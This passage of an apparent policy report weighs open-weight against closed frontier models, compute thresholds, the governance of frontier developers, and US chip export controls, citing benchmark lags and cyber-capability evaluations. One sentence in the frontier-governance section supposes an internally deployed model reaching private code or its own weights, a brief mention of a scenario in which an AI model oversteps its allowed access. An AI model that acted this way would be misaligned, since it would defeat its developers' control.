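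Developers can also train a released model further. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Anyone with the weights of GLM-5.2 could have tried the same. Further training can be much cheaper than training a new model from scratch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives the compute cost of R1's reinforcement learning as about $294,000, compared with $5.576 million for the base model. Developers have since put much more compute into post-training, so it probably costs more now relative to the base model.

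Some developers share more than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) provides six models along with 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code for each step, and 380 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Other groups can use these to see which methods worked and to resume training from a partly trained model. Such releases also make future training cheaper, which adds to the access effect.

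### Models that run at home

People can run smaller open-weight models without renting computing power. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

Whether a model fits on a machine depends mainly on the machine's memory. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Users can round them to four bits, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality. The table applies this to four of the K2-Horizon models.

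| Parameters | Weights as released | Rounded to four bits | A machine that can hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 375 billion | 758 GB | about 190 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| 32 billion | 70 GB | about 18 GB | A high-end gaming graphics card |
| 7 billion | 18 GB | about 4.5 GB | A laptop |
| 0.9 billion | 2.2 GB | about 0.6 GB | A phone |

This matters for compute controls because a cloud company can check who rents a server of B300 chips, but nobody can check what people do with gaming cards they already own. If the one-year figure still holds, home computers could run models with capabilities that only the leading developers have today by the end of 2027.

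This may not hold for every capability. Epoch AI's comparison rests on benchmark scores, which may overstate what small models can do. Long tasks also need a lot of working memory, and a gaming card has little left after loading the weights. One commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a programmer who uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, says the small model needs close supervision. The commenter sometimes prefers it for that reason, because it forces them to keep understanding their own code, but this would be a serious defect for an attacker who wanted to leave a model working unattended.

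Using larger open-weight models through a host often costs less than using an equally capable closed model. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated company network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes.

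### Measured lags

Researchers have no good way to observe when criminals or small companies first get a capability, but they can compare the dates on which closed and open-weight models first reached the same test score. Epoch AI has done this for general capability and, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), for hacking. AISI and CAISI tested particular open-weight models and looked for closed models with similar results. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

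| Source | Ability tested | Period or date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public benchmarks | About May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private benchmarks | About May 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
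| Raschka | General | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, given as three months in the headline, has a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch measured how much later open-weight models reached each level on its capabilities index. It ignored score differences small enough to be chance, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counts as matching GPT-4, which scored 126.

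For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models, and requiring them to have the higher score outright raised the lag from four months to six. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures is smaller than this two-month change, so it is weak evidence that the gap has grown.

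### Public tests and private ones

The longest lags in the table come from private benchmarks, whose questions are not available to developers. *How far behind are open models* sets a series of score thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, in January 2025.

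The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. This is probably because some developers of open-weight models let test questions into their training data or tune their models to score higher on well-known tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too short for the same reason.

Private benchmarks also have problems, most of which make the lag look longer. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, which can lower a model's score by setting it up badly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the supposedly private benchmarks, which may have helped closed models pass thresholds early. When a benchmark had not covered every important model, the analysis relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which comparisons were fair, though people checked its choices and overruled some.

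Reports from people who use the models for real work mostly support the longer lags. In *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), physicists say that open-weight models are noticeably less useful to them, and that people commonly put the lag at six months to a year. Stewart reports that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Closed developers have more business customers and so get more feedback from real use, which may explain part of the gap.

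### When to stop the clock

A lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 29 days later, no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days.

The gap is therefore at its smallest when measured on the day an open-weight model is released. Suppose a new open-weight model appears every three months and is always two months behind on its release day. The lag then grows from two months to five before the next release, and averages 3.5. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's daily average.

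Much of the apparent disagreement about hacking also comes from measuring the lag to different dates. On Epoch AI's index for cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry measures from those releases to October, which gives a lag of six to seven months. Measured to mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the lag is about four to five months, close to what AISI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

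All these methods measure how long open-weight models took to close past gaps, but nobody can yet say how long today's gap will last. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. An open-weight model could take much more or much less than 93 days to reach 368.

### Choice of measure

How far Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, lagged behind closed models depends heavily on the test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so the lag was zero. Raschka put the lag at 71 days, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o that May. But on the benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

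Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing changed just as much in six weeks. When Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, the model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, as Willison noted. By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models had come out in the meantime. Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in this index, so Raschka used a different index to compare models over several years.

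The lag may be longer on long tasks than on short ones. AISI gave GLM-5.2 70 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each, and found it about as good as closed models from four months earlier. It also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. This fits the earlier calculation, in which longer tasks converge later, but AISI considers the result weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks to test on.

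### Models that nobody outside has seen

Most estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Its developer may have had it for months by then, or may have a better one that it never releases. Epoch AI and Raschka both mention this as a reason the true gap may be larger.

How much unreleased models matter depends on why someone is measuring the lag. A company deciding whether to use an open-weight model can ignore models that leading developers haven't released. Someone who wants to know how long a dangerous capability takes to spread should count from its first appearance in any model, including private ones. If a developer tests a model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the capability took seven months to spread.

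Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without putting it on general sale. About five months later, in late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 now had similar abilities. Barry's index suggests that GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind, scoring 160 to Mythos Preview's 165. Stewart warns that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

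### Is the gap closing?

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew until the spring of 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the gap shrank between 2025 and July 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" since then. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Kimi's weights came out.

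Simple extrapolation has not worked well. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended an earlier trend of a narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models, and forecast that an open-weight model would match the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka found that the best open-weight model was three months behind on that date.

If frontier progress speeds up, the gap in ability can widen even while the lag in months stays the same. A steady lag also means that openly available models keep getting more dangerous. An open-weight model five months behind the frontier in late 2026 can carry out attacks that no model could a year earlier.

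In general capability, the best open-weight models seem to be three to six months behind the best publicly available closed models on well-known tests, and perhaps eight to ten months behind on tests that model developers can't prepare for. In hacking, a lag of four to seven months fits most of the evidence.

### What a lag does not show about training costs

The lag between frontier and open-weight models depends on which models developers choose to release, so a short lag doesn't show that frontier models quickly become cheap to train. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 tomorrow, the lag would fall to zero without changing anyone's training costs. The lag would start to grow if every developer of open-weight models stopped releasing them, even while training became steadily cheaper.

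Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, by using a lot of compute rather than by training more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama, while Anthropic used about 2.7 × 10^25 to train Claude. Meta then released Llama's weights for free.

Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. If better algorithms explained all of that, they would be improving about 170-fold a year, while the highest published estimate is about 60-fold. However, Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 may do better on public tests than in real use. Its training may also have drawn on other companies' models.

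Published training costs can understate what a newcomer would have to spend. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for its base model excludes earlier research and trial runs, which a newcomer starting from nothing would have to pay for in some form. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 with only some additional post-training, but a newcomer without GLM-5.2 would first have to train an equally good base model.

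If open releases stopped, small actors would still have the models they had already downloaded and could keep improving them. To get anything much more capable without a closed developer's permission, they would have to train it themselves, steal it or distil it. The smallest actors that had to train their own would wait years rather than months.

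## The case for governing frontier developers through compute

Once a developer releases a model's weights, rules about training runs can't keep its capabilities from anyone who can pay to run it. Governments may still want such rules for the few developers at the frontier, who will usually have the next dangerous capability before anyone else does. Pilz and colleagues make this argument, and so do Sastry and colleagues, who draw on them for it. It has four premises:

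1. The gravest new capabilities appear first in the most capable models.
2. The most capable models need the most compute.
3. Regulators can see compute on that scale and, if necessary, withhold it.
4. Finding out early about a dangerous capability, and placing duties on the developers who have it, reduces harm.

If all four are true, compute controls keep a use at the frontier even when they no longer limit the spread of older capabilities.

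Pilz and colleagues say only that governing frontier developers through compute works "at least for a time", and Sastry and colleagues are just as cautious. If a fixed level of capability is enough to cause harm, the argument applies to less of the danger each year. Sastry and colleagues add that the number of leading developers may grow if extra compute stops bringing worthwhile gains, or if large training runs stop needing large data centres.

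### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

Hacking has followed the expected pattern, with a frontier developer reaching the capability first. Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks about five months before any open-weight model had similar abilities. This makes sense because hacking draws on programming, planning and persistence, which tend to improve as a model improves generally.

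This case fits biology less well, because a regulator who watched only the largest training runs would miss models the size of AlphaFold. The first version took 10^20 FLOP to train, which one Nvidia H100 chip running at 30% of its maximum speed can perform in about four days. Sastry and colleagues report that its much better successor, AlphaFold 2, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, at least a hundred times less than GPT-4. At the same speed, 39 H100s can perform 10^23 FLOP in 100 days.

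The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, describes problems with this threshold. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, a Meta science model with biological abilities, would probably not have counted as a biological model. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below the threshold, and a threshold low enough to include the first version of AlphaFold would cover a great many university laboratories.

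Sastry and colleagues accept that low-compute models of this kind need other policies. Pilz and colleagues claim only that most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models, and the argument should rest on that weaker claim. A specialised model does only part of an attacker's work. Someone with a promising protein design still has to plan experiments, obtain materials and work out why the first attempts failed, and a general model could help with all of that. So frontier models matter in biology too, though it is hard to say how much of the danger lies in each part of the work.

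### Whether the best models still need the most compute

Compute explains most of the difference in scores between successive frontier models, as we saw when comparing developers. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, similarly defends thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

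Hooker thinks compute is a poor proxy for risk, partly because small models keep overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

Counting parameters exaggerates the difference, because developers now train small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute, not the twentieth that the parameter counts suggest. In both pairs, the small model is also the newer one, so these are examples of the access effect. To show that compute no longer identifies the leaders, we would need small models that beat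 the best large models of the same date. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, but it came out almost six months later.

Hooker's criticism of the specific thresholds is stronger. The EU chose 10^25 operations and the US government 10^26, but neither explained why, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. This is a serious problem if a threshold is meant to separate safe models from dangerous ones. It matters less if the threshold is meant to identify the leading developers, because it then only has to fall somewhere below the compute they use and above what most other developers use.

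GPT-5 poses a different problem, since OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer, OpenAI didn't have enough compute, or enough of it in one place, to scale up pre-training while also serving customers and running experiments. It could release a better model sooner by improving the model's reasoning. A small company couldn't have done the same, because the experiments and post-training also took a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator trying to identify frontier developers would therefore do better to look at each developer's total compute than at its largest single run.

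### Capability bought after training

Developers can also improve a model's output by using more compute each time they run it. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Hooker cites a study in which techniques applied after training, including these, improved models about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length and make repeated attempts. The European and American thresholds both count only training compute, so a developer could stay well below either and make up the difference by using more compute when the model runs.

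Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens on one problem therefore uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and a thousand attempts use 2 × 10^20. Anyone with a server of eight H100 chips could run those thousand attempts in about a day at 30% of the server's maximum speed, though generating text is often less efficient than that. A developer that saved nearly 10^26 FLOP on training could use it to work on about 500,000 problems, with a thousand attempts at each.

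A company that solves hard problems for millions of customers would quickly use up the saving and still need large data centres. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need clusters of that size, regulators may already be monitoring those clusters. But a criminal with one problem to solve needs only an open-weight model and a server rented for a day, which rules about large clusters would not cover.

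Leading developers can also use inference scaling, and they have better models and more chips. Inference scaling therefore weakens the assumption that everything below a threshold is harmless more than it changes who is ahead.

Ansari examines 20 ways to govern inference directly and finds that commercial providers already use technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. Cloud companies would also find inference harder to monitor than training. A customer training a large model is easy to notice and commits to a long job, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often from other programs, and reading them intrudes on people's privacy. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still necessary but not sufficient.

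### A far more efficient method

A new way of building AI could weaken the argument more than inference does. Hooker points out that predictions based on the methods used before 2012 would have been useless once deep neural networks became dominant, and expects the next large gain in efficiency to require another new design. Barnett agrees that a much more efficient paradigm could make training thresholds obsolete.

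Such a discovery wouldn't necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones. The Transformer greatly improved efficiency, and it helped the largest training runs most. The leaders would lose their lead only if the new method worked well on a few chips and gained little from more of them. A small laboratory might also find the method first and keep it secret for a while, and a regulator who looked for big spenders would miss that laboratory.

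Developers are spending heavily in the expectation that larger scale will keep producing better models. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that a later essay by Hooker, *On the slow death of scaling*, appeared just as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI infrastructure. Developers could be wrong about scale, but while they keep spending like this, regulators can at least tell from compute use who is trying to lead.

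### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference. The unit is the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
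| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at roughly 16 million, so the five used a little under 40% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15–20%, and their share is probably growing. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years.

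Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Their share grew while existing capabilities became much cheaper to reproduce.

This makes the leaders easy to find, but others might still be able to train a large model. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 39,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the world's working supply, for 100 days. The chips not held by the five largest owners would be enough for more than a hundred such runs at once, if their owners could bring them together. A newcomer would still need a site drawing around 50 megawatts before cooling, and would have trouble hiding it. Spreading the training over many smaller sites could make it harder to detect, but it would still take a great deal of compute.

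It is harder to tell what chips are doing than to confirm that they exist. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, for billing. Ansari's earlier survey of hardware controls describes software that used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work.

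Monitoring compute need not affect many people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

### Who could withhold it

A government can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies that rent them hardware. Cloud providers can act quickly when they want to. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

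Sastry and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could require a developer to submit audit results before a large deployment. They would leave the decision to approve it to regulators, since cloud companies earn money when deployments go ahead. Some cloud companies also have a reason to refuse, because they compete with their customers. Anthropic rents compute from Google and SpaceX, which both develop their own models, so the power to cut off a customer could benefit a competitor as well as the public.

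Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, and SpaceX owns large data centres too. No outside provider can switch these off, so a government would have to order the developer itself to stop. The government could still restrict the supply of new chips, but that would take months or years to affect a company that already has a million of them.

### What a regulator can do with early knowledge

Regulators can use training compute to decide which developers to watch, but not what to require of them. As Hooker notes, two models trained with the same compute look equally risky by this measure, even if only one has had any safety training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends thresholds, calls them "one tool among many" and recommends combining them with other measures, such as tests of what a model can do. Crossing a threshold would then trigger the tests, and the results would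 determine which duties apply.

Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities, assess the risks and share what they find. The benefit is mostly that governments get more time to prepare. In the earlier example, a developer tests a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after that. A government that learns of a dangerous capability when training ends has seven months to prepare, instead of the four it would have if it learned at release.

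Preparation helps only if the tests find the capability and someone acts on the results. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is an encouraging example, but it was voluntary. A legal duty matters most for a developer that would rather not test for the capability, or that finds it and releases the model anyway. Such a developer also has the strongest reason to make its tests easy to pass.

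Early knowledge also matters because developers can use a powerful model internally long before they sell it. Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be worse inside the company, where a model could more easily reach private code or its own weights. A law that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss this period, while a duty that starts with a large training run would cover it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reports that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but that its duties for running models remain undeveloped.

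Oversight also creates risks, which weaken the claim that it reduces harm. If a regulator collects details of how the leading developers train their models, that information could be stolen from the regulator too, and a leak would speed up the spread of the capabilities the regulator is worried about. Sastry and colleagues also warn that powerful companies may try to turn compute controls to their own advantage. They recommend that regulators collect only the information they need, and that courts and independent inspectors be able to check how regulators use their powers.

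### Keeping the threshold at the frontier

A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more models that are not at the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have exceeded 10^26. If the largest training runs grow 5-fold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest run in about 17 months. A regulator with a small staff would then spend much of its time on models that are no longer exceptional.

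Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, based on an index of several measures rather than compute alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which three academic and policy leaders prepared at the governor's request, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It says lawmakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level. Sastry and colleagues want thresholds reviewed at least once a year.

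A moving compute threshold suits oversight of the leading developers, but the same threshold can't also keep a fixed capability out of small actors' reach. A regulator has to raise the threshold as training runs grow to keep watching only the frontier, but would have to lower it as algorithms improve to keep denying small actors that capability.

### Laws aimed at frontier developers

The EU's threshold is in force, and several American states now have frontier laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the state's choices in implementing it. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's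 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has produced drafts but no statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that goes further, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. In December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections.

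A compute threshold is useful mainly for finding developers that regulators don't yet know about and for applying the same rule to every developer. A government hardly needs one to know that it should audit OpenAI or Google.

### Knowing, setting conditions and stopping

The claim that compute lets governments "govern" frontier developers may mean that governments can know these developers exist, set conditions on them or stop them. Falling training costs affect these three powers very differently.

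Identifying frontier developers, and roughly what they are building, is the use of compute controls that holds up best as training gets cheaper. It depends on the leaders spending far more than others, and greater efficiency gives them no reason to spend less, since each dollar now buys more. The tools for this use are also the most mature. Ansari's hardware survey rates cloud billing records and basic power monitoring as usable today. However, regulators can infer less and less about a model from its operation count, which leaves out secret improvements in algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers effective compute a promising alternative, but a regulator could calculate it only with the developer's help. Over time, regulators will rely less on operation counts and more on test results to understand frontier models.

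To set conditions on frontier developers, a government needs something it can withhold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving the newest AI chips, which are in short supply, only to developers who accept oversight. The paper argues that the burden would be small, because only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. As training gets cheaper, a developer content with last year's capabilities could more easily refuse oversight and do without these chips, but one that wants to lead would still need them. Governments can also fine a company with offices and customers in their territory, whatever chips it uses.

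The conditions still lose some of their effect as each capability spreads. A rule that makes a company screen its customers does little once those customers can download a similar model, which recent lags suggest often takes less than a year. The regulator can keep the latest capabilities covered by applying the rule to each new frontier model, though the rule will be effective for only a short time in each case.

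Efficiency gains most weaken a government's power to stop a developer. A government could order the leading developers to halt a training run and, where they rent their chips, have the cloud companies enforce the order. But if other developers continue, the halt only briefly delays the capability. On the newer central estimates, a developer with $10 million could match a model that cost $100 million to train about 10 months earlier. Barnett argues that governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms to hold AI back for more than a few months.

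Sastry and colleagues describe hardware that might make a stop easier to enforce. Chips could be designed not to work in clusters above a certain size, or to start a large job only after several parties approve it, as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. These are still proposals, and Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Even at the slower rate of progress in the worked example, 3.92-fold a year, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $55,000 after five and a half years, the shortest time in that estimate.

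Timing matters more for stopping than for the other two powers. To stop a dangerous training run before it starts, a government has to control large clusters of chips. Once the model has been trained, the government has to find every copy, and Barnett points out that even a developer who deleted them all might be unable to prove it to a rival state.

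## Whether export controls still hold back a rival state's developers

A government can inspect, fine or shut down the developers in its own territory. It can't do this to developers in a rival state, so it tries to limit the chips they can get. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Chinese developers are a hard case because they have far more chips than a criminal or a university group, but far fewer than OpenAI or Google.

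The argument over these controls has centred on DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on V3, a month later. DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after R1 came out, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Allen explained the figure in testimony to Congress. DeepSeek used 2,788,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and priced each hour at $2:

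2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

With about 2,000 chips, the run would have taken 58 days.

The figure covers one successful training run at a rental price. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, as well as staff, data and infrastructure. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, many more than the 2,000 it used for V3's final run. Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the 50,000 chips would have cost about $1 billion. At that price, the 2,000 chips for the final run would have cost about $40 million to buy.

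DeepSeek probably got many of these chips legally. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the first US controls and could sell it to China until the government tightened the rules in October 2023. For DeepSeek's purposes, it performed about as well as the H100 that American companies used, according to a January 2025 analysis by Heim and Huang. DeepSeek had also bought 10,000 of the older A100 chips before any restrictions applied. V3 is therefore weak evidence about what a developer can do under the stricter rules.

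### The case that efficiency had defeated the controls

The best technical version of this argument came out a month before V3. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined how the Chinese company Tencent used Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip that the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell to China, for its Hunyuan-Large model. They argued that better software and modelling techniques had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. A limit on chip performance works only if good models need chips above the limit, and efficiency gains keep reducing what a model of a given quality needs.

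Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) goes further and argues that the controls may be speeding China up. Limited compute forced DeepSeek's engineers to find more efficient methods, which engineers with plenty of compute have little reason to look for. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. The article also warned that Chinese companies could buy restricted chips on the black market or rent them abroad, and both practices have since become large businesses.

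Eichengreen (2025) compares today's export controls with earlier US restrictions on exporting advanced computers that could help France build a hydrogen bomb. IBM obtained exemptions, French scientists used slightly older machines when they had to, and France tested a bomb in August 1968. Eichengreen concludes that the controls caused only a brief delay.

The claim that scarcity helps is the weakest part of this case. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, argues that American developers also work constantly on efficiency. Scarcity gives engineers a reason to economise, but it also limits the experiments they can run to find out how. If less compute led to better research, startups with hardly any would be ahead of the companies that have spent the most on chips.

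In remarks that Heim and Huang quote, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the company needed four times as much computing power to get comparable results, partly because it used data less efficiently. He also said that DeepSeek's problem had never been funding but "the embargo on high-end chips."

### The case that costs fell on schedule

Amodei argues that the low cost of DeepSeek's V3 was about what anyone should have expected. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, so his judgement of V3 deserves some caution. His argument is still worth examining.

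Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4-fold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so training an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thinks DeepSeek's V3 was worse than Sonnet, by as much as if Sonnet had been trained with half the compute. On the existing trend, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

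Amodei says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $45 million, V3 was exactly on trend, but if it cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. Either way, the saving is far smaller than the thousandfold ratio people got by comparing V3's final run with the total spending of American companies.

Amodei expected American developers to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they didn't already have and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. He expected them to spend the savings on better models rather than cut their budgets. Heim and Huang make the same point using the access and performance effects, which Heim helped define. The efficiency that let DeepSeek train V3 on 2,000 H800s would also let a developer with 200,000 newer chips train a much stronger model.

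Heim and Huang also thought it was too early to judge the controls. Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. The controls would not be fully tested until Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argued that the controls were meant to limit China's total compute for training, and that one successful project didn't show they had failed.

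Both sides can accept the same account of V3's cost, because they disagree mainly about what the controls were for. If the aim was to keep China from ever having a model as good as GPT-4, the controls failed. If it was to keep Chinese developers behind the leaders, V3 alone isn't enough to judge whether the controls worked, and we have to look at what has happened since.

### The gap since DeepSeek

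Amodei's prediction about spending has held up well, as the growth of Anthropic's own compute budget shows. He also expected the major American companies to widen their lead over DeepSeek in chips, which was then a factor of two or three. The gap probably has grown, given how far Anthropic outspent Minimax and Zhipu AI in 2025, although neither of those is DeepSeek.

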